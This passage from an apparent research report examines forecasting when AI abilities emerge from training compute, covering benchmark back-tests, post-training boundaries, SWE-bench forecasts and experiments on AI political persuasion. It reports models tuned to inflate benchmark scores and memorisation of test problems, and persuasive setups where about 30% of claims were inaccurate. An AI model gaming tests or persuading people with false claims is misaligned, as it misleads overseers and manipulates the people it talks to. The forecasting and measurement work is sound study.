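Back-tests also let researchers compare design choices using known answers. Snell and colleagues tried a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples and another in its logarithm, and the logarithmic version generally gave better forecasts on the same four tests. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it means errors on those tests probably understate errors on a new test.

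### From reach to warning time

Reach becomes time when the fitted models include the largest ones in existence. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. The research group gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. The warning time in years is then ln(reach) / ln(5):

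| Reach | Time at 5 times a year | Time at 6 to 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 5 months | 4 to 6 months |
| 4.3 | 11 months | 10 to 13 months |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 2.6 to 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.9 to 5.0 years |

These are upper limits on the warning time. OpenAI's forecast for code started from small models rather than its largest, so it was for the model OpenAI was already about to train, not one four years away. Better data and training methods can also make an ability appear sooner by reducing the compute it needs.

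By the same conversion, setting the threshold 0.1 nats too low in the Chinchilla example would make the forecast about two years late, and setting it 0.1 nats too high would make it 1.4 years early. The forecasts from the two curves through the same pair of scores differ by almost five years.

Growth in compute may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a reach of 4.3 would correspond to 14 months of growth. Developers could compensate by using more chips.

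### Stating the uncertainty

A useful forecast gives the probability that an ability will have appeared by each of several levels of compute, and the probability that it will not appear within that range. It also has to specify the score that counts as success, the text used to measure loss, the ratio of tokens to parameters, and whether testers may use fine-tuning, tools or repeated attempts. Otherwise two people could look at the same model and disagree about whether the forecast was right.

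Those probabilities should include uncertainty about the form of the curve. A forecaster who finds the logistic curve and the direct law equally plausible should give about a 50% chance that the score will pass half by 10^26 FLOP, however precise the measurements were. Averaging the two midpoints on a log scale would give about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches neither curve.

The usual error bars don't account for the choice of formula. Many researchers use a bootstrap, refitting the same formula to random resamples of the data and reporting the spread. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that this spread shrinks as data accumulate even if the formula is wrong. They fitted six formulas to the original Chinchilla data and predicted the loss of the runs with the most compute. The typical error ranged from 0.8% for their own formula to 6.7% for two others, which were at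 a disadvantage because they combined model size and data into one quantity or ignored one of them. At Chinchilla's loss, 6.7% is 0.13 nats. For one of those two formulas, the bootstrap put the error between 5.8% and 8.0%, a range that didn't reveal how much better another formula would do.

Bryant and Liu recommend conformal prediction, which bases the range on a formula's past errors. They sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the 40% that used the least, and record its errors on the rest. They repeat this, raising the cutoff in steps of 5%. The middle 90% of all these errors becomes the range for the next forecast. The range accounts for systematic error in the formula if future errors resemble past ones.

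That condition fails at a threshold. If a score has been flat, every earlier forecast that it would stay flat was correct, so just before the rise the conformal range would be narrow and centred on chance. Lee and colleagues' network has a related weakness, because it assumes that a falling error curve will not break again. A forecaster of emergence therefore has to add an explicit probability of an unseen break. The forecaster can estimate it by counting how often flat scores on similar tasks rose within the next tenfold increase in compute.

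Some of the uncertainty would remain even with a perfect fit. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 95% ranges for benchmark scores on two public leaderboards, and nearly all of them contained the true score. The width of the ranges came mainly from variation between models that the fitted abilities could not explain, rather than from error in estimating the constants, so adding more models of the same kind would narrow them only slightly.

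### A test that could settle the dispute

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. Howe's pre-registered tests are an example of this, although they cover only very small models and timing within a run. Howe defined success by a fixed score because definitions based on each run's own maximum had failed twice in earlier experiments.

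A similar test across model sizes could use a series of models trained on the same text at 20 tokens per parameter. The organisers would release the models trained with up to 10^21 FLOP, or about 3 billion parameters, and then train larger ones with 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, for reaches of 10 and 100. They would choose perhaps 40 tasks on which every released model scores at chance. Some would be tasks that even the larger models should never learn, such as questions about facts removed from the training text. Fine-tuning or hints might still raise scores on these tasks, so including them would show which methods wrongly predict an ability from any such improvement.

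Before the larger runs began, each team would publish its code, the probability that each task would pass a fixed score at each size, and an 80% range for the score. The organisers would compare the teams' forecasts against a simple rule that gives every task the same probability of emerging, based on past experience. If a team's ranges were well calibrated, about 32 of the 40 would contain the true score, with a standard deviation of 2.5 if the tasks were independent. If the ranges had only 60% coverage, the expected number would be 24. Chance variation in training a model can affect its scores on many tasks at once, so the organisers would need several seeds at 10^22 FLOP and a second series trained on different text.

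If repeated sampling gave the best forecasts at a reach of 100, that would support the view that measurable progress begins far below the threshold. If only fine-tuning and hints beat the simple rule, the flat scores would have been of little use, however finely measured. If broken curves succeeded, that would mean breaks in real language models are gradual enough to detect in advance. If no method beat the simple rule, the sceptics would be right about these tasks and reaches.

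## Do compute and data still determine reasoning ability?

A controlled test of forecasting methods would use the same training text and ratio of tokens to parameters for every model. Developers rarely hold these constant, and they also change the architecture and what happens after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A threshold stated in pretraining compute can therefore change or become much less informative.

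Some improvements act like extra compute. If a better architecture reaches every loss with a quarter of the compute, a forecaster can divide the old compute threshold for an ability by four, for example from 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Improvements made after pretraining work differently. In post-training, developers train a finished base model further, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, or by distillation, which uses a stronger model's output as training material. They can also let the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The usual estimate of pretraining compute, 6ND, includes none of this.

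### How the training data fix the link between loss and ability

Whether a model gains an ability at all can depend on the text it is trained on. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a scaling law for models trained on a mixture that included code. At 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the law gives a HumanEval pass rate of about 30%, while their models trained only on web text were still at chance with the same compute.

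Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, separated the effect of data from that of other choices. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to common tests. The second loss followed the first along a power law:

L_test = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses a model trained on that corpus can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining corpus moved this curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one corpus shifted it slightly. Changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings hardly moved it, and neither did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different design.

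For a fixed corpus, a better architecture lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss, but it probably doesn't lower the loss at which an ability appears. A new corpus can change both.

This is why Lourie and colleagues, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trust small experiments only when the data are fixed. A design with a better loss law then needs less compute to reach any given loss and therefore, they argue, any given level of ability.

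This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Mayilvahanan's group measured loss on the correct answers, not accuracy, and the power law held even on ARC Challenge, where a Mamba model never did better than guessing. Lourie's group did compare accuracy with loss, but on tasks that very small models can partly do, such as ARC Easy. Neither experiment shows that models with equal loss are equally good at hard reasoning problems.

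### Following a worked solution

Harder problems need a measure closer to the reasoning. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how well a model predicts a worked solution, which can be done on finished models, whatever their post-training. The paper uses ten token-level statistics, such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. It weights each statistic in eight ways, some of which emphasise rare tokens or points where the model is unsure.

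None of these 80 measures worked well everywhere, so the researchers learned a combination from four tests and used it to rank models on two others. The table gives the rank correlation with the models' actual scores.

| Test | Loss on web text | Combined measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| USACO (competition programming) | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.37 | 0.73 |

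A model that cannot finish a solution may still recognise many of its steps, so such measures can separate models with similar scores. But the experiment ranks existing models and does not show how much compute a new model would need to succeed.

The paper's 18-fold forecast of accuracy comes closer to answering that question, but it covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and ten easier multiple-choice tests. Its average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a curve fitted to compute, although the compute curve was more accurate on three of the ten tests. On the hard tests, the researchers extrapolated only the measures themselves, over about a fourfold increase in compute during pretraining.

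### The score attainable after post-training

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, kept pretraining compute as the starting point but changed the question. They asked how high a model with a given pretraining budget can score once people have applied the best current post-training to it. Their answer is a curve near the top of the observed scores, which they call a capability boundary:

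Score = y₀ + h · σ(a + β · log₁₀ C)

C is the compute used to pretrain the base model, σ is the standard S-curve, y₀ is the floor, h is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The researchers fitted the curve so that about 98% of models would fall on or below it, by penalizing a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below.

They did not use the single best score at each level of compute, because one odd model can determine it. For example, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on the hardest problems in MATH, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 8%.

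Zhang and colleagues used data from about 5,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and about 2,400 others that they tested themselves, released between April 2024 and March 2026. Most derived from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. To see whether the boundary lasted, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it on the next period's.

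| Test | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Moved somewhat |
| BBH (hard BIG-bench tasks) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% | Moved up |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Three of the stable tests involve a good deal of reasoning, so the drift concerns mathematics more than reasoning in general. The format of the tests may explain part of the drift. MATH and IFEval require a written answer, so a model can reason at length first. The leaderboard scores the other four by comparing the probabilities of listed options, so a model can't write out its reasoning before answering.

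The stability result is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers checked each curve only at levels of compute it had been fitted to, so they tested whether it held over time but not whether it extended to other levels of compute. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

Post-training accounts for much of the score on some tests and little on others. On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, base models already came close to the post-training boundary, but on MATH and IFEval they fell well below it. Zhang and colleagues also found that compute predicted this boundary better than it predicted base models' scores. A base model with more compute often scored lower than one with less, whereas the boundary rose much more consistently with compute. The comparison pools every kind of post-training, so it doesn't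 show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from distillation. Phi-1.5 gives some idea of how much text from a stronger model can help, since it matched Llama 2 7B on MMLU with about a seventieth of the compute.

In a separate fit of scores against model size and time, the mathematics score attainable with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the period studied to 94% at the end. The attainable MMLU-Pro score at the same size rose from 15% to 52%.

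These figures hold the number of parameters fixed, not compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, but 10^24 FLOP, about 50 times as much, on 13 trillion tokens. Longer training could therefore explain part of the rise. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the newest models against compute, the MATH boundary had risen mainly at the high-compute end, with little sign of improvement below it. A simple efficiency gain, such as a method that acted like four times the compute, would instead move the whole curve to the left.

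Model size still mattered too, and on both tests its estimated benefit was greater at the end of the period covered by the data than at the start. Among frontier models, however, extra pretraining compute showed no clear benefit on MATH or on a practice version of AIME, while scores on the hardest part of GPQA still rose with it. Pretraining compute alone is therefore useful for predicting a recent frontier model's science score, but of very little use for predicting its mathematics scores.

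### Tools and thinking time

How people run a trained model can change its score as much as a new generation of training. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three simple tools solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems checked by engineers. The best public setup using the same model scored 62.2%. Such setups often combine extra thinking time or repeated attempts with prompts written for the test, so the 29-point gap reflects their combined effect.

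Better tools can also change how much model size appears to matter. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models on a harder successor test, both with a bare command line and with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

| Model | Bare command line | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

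The full model beat nano by 13 points with the command line but by fewer than 3 with Codex. A forecaster would see a clear benefit from scale in the command-line results and almost none in the Codex results.

Elaborate tools do not always help. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with a bare command line and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Better training can also raise scores without increasing a model's size. On the same leaderboard, the 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 scored 70% and 86% with the same tools. More training data may account for some of that gain, along with better algorithms and post-training.

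### Training on the test task

Training on material that resembles a test can make an ability look emergent if the larger models in a comparison had more of it than the smaller ones. The remedy that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. In this invented four-option test, only the largest model saw much task-like text in pretraining:

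| Training compute (FLOP) | Score as released | Score after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 25% | 33% |
| 10^22 | 25% | 42% |
| 10^23 | 26% | 51% |
| 10^24 | 59% | 60% |

Before fine-tuning, the models' scores suggest a threshold just above 10^23 FLOP. After fine-tuning, the threshold disappears and scores rise by nine points for every tenfold increase in compute. This trend is much easier to extrapolate, but it forecasts performance after fine-tuning on the task, so it would not have predicted the third model's original score of 26%. A forecaster therefore has to decide which of the two scores to predict before fitting a curve.

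Training on the actual test questions is a different problem because it can raise a score without improving the underlying ability. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held in February of that year. If models had learned its questions, those released after the contest should have done better on it than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. Across 90 models, the difference was in that direction but could easily have been chance (p = 0.15), though the result doesn't rule out a modest effect.

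### Forecasts by release date

When so many things change at once, a forecaster can give up on separating them and extrapolate from the calendar. Pimpale and colleagues did this in two steps:

Elo = c · date + d

Score = σ(e · Elo + f)

Elo is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The researchers fitted the first line to the highest-rated models of their time and the second curve to all the models they had.

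They back-tested several methods on 38 models. For the best models of each period, predicting Elo from release date and then performance from Elo gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Replacing Elo with a general-ability score from other benchmarks reduced this to 8.2, while the best compute-based method had an error of 10.5. Across all models, compute did better than release date, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6. Release date is a poor predictor of an ordinary model's performance because weak models come out every month. Some test periods were only two months long, so the back-test was a poor guide to the accuracy of longer forecasts.

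In February 2025 the group forecast SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026. They made a low-elicitation forecast, which assumed their own simple tools, and a high-elicitation forecast, which assumed the best public setup.

One can judge the second forecast by the best published scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the record at 80.9% in February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The *SWE-bench Verified* page on There's AI For That dates that score, by Claude Opus 4.5, to November 2025. An unofficial list for April 2026 on insidejob.pages.dev (2026) gives a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which was not generally available. The closest match for the low-elicitation forecast is Vals AI, which gives every model only a command line.

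| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| High elicitation, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Low elicitation, January 2026 | 54% | 76.4% |
| High elicitation reaches 90% | Around March 2026 | By April 2026 |
| Low elicitation reaches 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 |

The high-elicitation forecast was good: it was 6 points too high in January, within the back-test error, and close on the date for reaching 90%. Its 95% range for that date ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so falling within it was not a demanding test. The low-elicitation forecast was 22 points too low and put the date at least 16 months too late.

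The two setups differ, since Pimpale's group stopped each attempt after 50 messages and Vals AI used a different program. Still, the forecast gap between simple and elaborate tools was 33 points, and the actual gap was under 5. Developers had probably trained the models to do much of what elaborate tools used to do for them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored models trained to reason at length, and the forecast for simple tools was too low.

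It is also unclear how well these scores measure programming ability. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass those 82 legitimately, the maximum score would be about 84%, yet the top score on Vals AI's list was 97%. Some of the flawed problems may be passable with luck or skill, but OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce parts of certain problems or their published fixes. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and reports that a major upgrade to its own testing setup in February 2026 raised scores significantly. The forecast was roughly right about the reported scores, but that does not show it was right about programming ability.

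Release dates are useful for forecasting because every released model has one, whereas developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. The trend over time also includes the effects of better data, algorithms and post-training without anyone having to measure them, and it estimates when an ability will emerge, which is what planners usually want to know.

For the same reason, a date cannot be converted into compute or data. Suppose the best rating rises by 120 points a year. Growth in compute might account for 90 of those points and everything else for 30, or compute for 30 and everything else for 90. The fitted line would be the same in both cases. But if the growth of compute (on a log scale) then halved, ratings would rise by 75 points a year in the first case and 105 in the second.

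Recent progress suggests that factors other than training compute have a large effect. According to OpenAI, frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a 13-fold increase in the odds of solving a problem. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have increased about 2.9-fold in that time. Compute alone could explain the jump if the scaling curve were unusually steep, but better training and tools are a more likely explanation.

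Extrapolating scores by date also works only once they have begun to rise. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation suits tasks AI can already partly do and fails on those it cannot do at all. For the latter, he starts from the human brain, which he takes to perform about 10^15 operations a second. Over the billion seconds of a person's first 30 years, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Frontier models had passed this figure about two years before he wrote, but still lacked many human abilities. Erdil concludes that they need better algorithms. If he is right, any estimate of the compute needed for an ability that models lack must also specify the algorithm.

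## Does persuasion have a threshold to forecast?

Forecasters can define ability in mathematics, coding or exams as the share of questions a model answers correctly. Persuasion has no correct answers, so measuring it takes experiments that test whether people's opinions change after they read a model's arguments or talk to it. AI companies and regulators count large-scale manipulation among the serious risks of advanced models. A forecast of how much compute would make a model dangerously persuasive would therefore be useful, but it would need a definition of "dangerously persuasive".

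### How experiments measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign some of them to a model that argues for the statement and the rest to a control group. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. If the first group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 8 points.

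In some experiments, the control group only gives its opinion. In others, it also talks to a chatbot about an unrelated topic, which keeps any effect of chatting with an AI out of the comparison. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), for example, a quarter of the participants discussed travel. The treatment also varies, from a single message that is the same for every reader to a conversation in which the model can answer each person's objections.

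Persuasion has no fixed floor or ceiling for an S-curve, unlike a multiple-choice test, where the guessing score and the perfect score set them. An effect of zero means the model did no better than the control condition, but it isn't a floor because effects can be negative. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes weaker models whose arguments often reinforced people's original views. The maximum depends on the audience, because someone who already rates a statement at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points.

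### Model size and single messages

Most of the evidence on scaling comes from a group led by Kobi Hackenburg at the University of Oxford. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 24 language models to write 720 messages on ten US political issues. They fine-tuned all the open models on the same instructions so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison. They showed the messages, each about 200 words long, to some of the 25,982 American adults in the study.

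A model of average size in the sample, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinions by 5.8 points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87), or about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in size. Adding a quadratic or cubic term, which would let the line bend, did not significantly improve the fit.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as sharply diminishing returns, because going from 70 to 700 billion parameters adds no more than going from 7 to 70 billion. But on the logarithmic scale that forecasters use, the result is a straight line, with no flat start, sudden rise or levelling off. They also note that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Yet their line predicts a gap of 4.7 points between 7 billion parameters and the 300 billion they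 assumed for those two models, so the near-tie is specific to the models compared and doesn't follow from the slope.

The researchers base their case for an approaching ceiling on a separate analysis that they had not planned. They scored each message from 0 to 3 for whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less were not persuasive at all, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect. The largest models already scored 3, so further growth could not raise their score.

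On this account, persuasion had something like an emergence threshold, which models reached when they learned to write a competent paragraph. Current models passed it long ago. The result applies to short messages and is an average across issues. The effect of model size varied so much between issues that, on some, larger models may have been barely more persuasive.

### Conversations, post-training and prompts

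Models can persuade people more through conversation than through a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a model for two to ten turns. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5.

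The researchers estimated the effect of scale from 17 models, with pretraining compute ranging from 7 × 10^21 to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

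The second row best isolates the effect of scale, because only the base model changes. The third row covers the models that people use, and its data are consistent with either a clear benefit from compute or none. Developers post-train these models in different and undisclosed ways, which can hide the effect of scale. Grok 3 had the highest estimated compute in the study but moved opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

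Other changes often mattered more than scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although both were thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones. Fine-tuning open models on 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect.

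Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points (1.8 to 2.8) over simply telling it to be persuasive. Personalisation, which gave the model information about the person's views or background, added only 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6).

Most of the successful changes also led models to make more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. They estimated that it would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, so the choice of audience alone can change the score by more than ten points.

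### From persuasion back to compute

If persuasion rises by a constant b points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of x points requires 10^(x/b) times as much compute. For b, the table uses the pooled slope of 1.59 and both ends of its interval.

| Gain wanted | Compute multiple if b = 2.13 | Compute multiple if b = 1.59 | Compute multiple if b = 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.9 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
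| 3 points | 26 | 77 | 640 |
| 5 points | 220 | 1,400 | 47,000 |

The slope is known to within about a third in either direction, which is fairly precise for an experiment on people. But because the slope is in the exponent, the compute needed for a gain of 5 points differs by a factor of about 210 between the two ends of the interval. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, that gain would take 4.5 years at the central estimate, with an interval of 3.4 to 6.7 years. The interval for the slope for developers' own models includes zero, so it sets no upper limit on the compute required.

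If parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion, 1,400 times the compute means about 37 times as many parameters and 37 times as many tokens. Llama 3 405B, the largest open model in the study, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a model 5 points more persuasive would need roughly 560 trillion.

As with mathematics and coding, such a forecast holds only if scale alone changes. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would take about 160 times the compute to match the 3.5-point improvement between the two versions of GPT-4o, and about 28 times to match the gain from the instruction to use facts. Choosing the best of several replies made Llama 3.1 8B as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o with about a fiftieth of the pretraining compute.

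### Newer models and expert persuaders

Experiments on newer models have mostly compared them with each other or with people, and do not provide a new scaling curve. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people. Grok 4 was the least persuasive, but its effect was still nearly four standard errors above zero. The study did not include human persuaders because earlier models had already outperformed them.

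Those people were not necessarily experts. In a stronger test, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with several groups of people, and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The effects below are relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Effect (points) |
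|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The result was 13.9 points in the newer experiments, compared with an average of 9.4 across conditions in 2025. The rise could come from better models or from any of three changes in the experiments. The newer ones used only the fact-based prompt, a different control group and ten issues that the debaters had chosen as the easiest to argue.

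"More persuasive than an expert" is one threshold that does not depend on an arbitrary number of points, and on this evidence models have crossed it. But the result depends on how much and how fast the model writes. The AI normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The same model can therefore exceed experts or only match them, depending on length and speed limits that are unrelated to its training.

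Results also depend on the outcome measured. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision four and a half months later. Changes in political attitudes lasted somewhat better, but the AI's effect still fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again after 5 to 10 months.

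### A smooth rise or an unseen break

These results may mean that persuasion has no threshold to discover. Scores rise steadily with the logarithm of size or compute, and nothing in the curve separates an acceptable level from a dangerous one, so someone has to choose the level. A forecaster can then estimate when models will reach it, but only within the wide range calculated above. Hackenburg's group also gives reasons to expect the rise to slow, since people may be persuadable only up to a point and can take in only so many claims.

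Alternatively, the experiments may be too short to show a break. A typical conversation is between strangers, lasts 9 to 14 minutes and covers an issue the researchers chose. A model that remembered someone for months could learn which arguments worked on that person, build trust and plan several conversations ahead. Small models might gain nothing from this because they cannot plan that far, while larger ones might gain a great deal. The small effect of personalisation is only weak evidence against this, because the models received a short profile rather than a long shared history.

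It is unclear from the data on lasting effects how repeated conversations would add up. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the total survived to the next, the total would be 10, 14 and 15.6 points just after the first three conversations and would never exceed 16.7. But at that rate almost nothing would be left after ten months, whereas in the 2026 follow-up 14% of the effect remained after a median of ten months. Part of the change may therefore last much longer, and that part could accumulate.

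Accumulation could be equally strong for small and large models, so it would not by itself be a break. To distinguish a break from a smooth rise, researchers would need to test models of many sizes with the same post-training. They would randomly assign people to have one conversation or many over several months, with the model's memory on for some and off for others. If the gain in persuasion per tenfold increase in compute stayed constant in every condition, that would support a smooth rise. If the gain became much larger above a certain model size, but only with memory and repeated contact, that would be evidence of a break.

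A small experiment could easily miss even a substantial break in the trend. If three models each had ten times the compute of the one before, and the gain doubled from 1.59 points at the first step to 3.18 at the second, an experiment would need about 4,200 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. This assumes that people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment for their starting views. The existing conversation data are sparsest at the highest compute, where a new break would matter most. Only two of the models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, had an estimated compute above 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and their developers had post-trained them differently.

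### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always consider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The three leading American developers treat manipulation differently, and none of the documents described here includes a persuasion score that would trigger safeguards.

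Google comes closest to defining a threshold. It added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical level at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause severe additional harm. The framework calls this level exploratory and does not specify how many points of attitude change count as substantial. It provides for alert thresholds, which signal that a model may soon reach a critical level, but these can rest on expert judgement as well as test results.

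Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that can produce the relevant numbers. They randomly assign people to a model told to steer them, a model without that explicit instruction, or no AI, and then measure changes in attitudes and behaviour. The experiments measure both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. A change in attitude alone doesn't show whether people were manipulated or responded to good arguments. *DeliberationBench* addresses this problem by comparing the changes a chatbot causes with those that occur when citizens discuss the same proposals in deliberative polls.

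OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, each graded from low to critical. The 2025 version tracks only three areas, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to other measures, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation again. It defines three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI says monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand.

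Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for persuasion. It mentions manipulation mainly as something a misaligned model might do. A company can set a numerical threshold for a hard-to-measure risk, since the policy defines automated AI research partly as a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* places harmful manipulation under a separate compliance framework but does not mention a score for it.

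The evidence lends some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring, because the harm from a persuasive model depends on how many people it reaches and for how long, which no test before release can measure. But a company can monitor only the models it runs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that matched GPT-4o is small enough to run on a laptop, where its developer cannot see how people use it.
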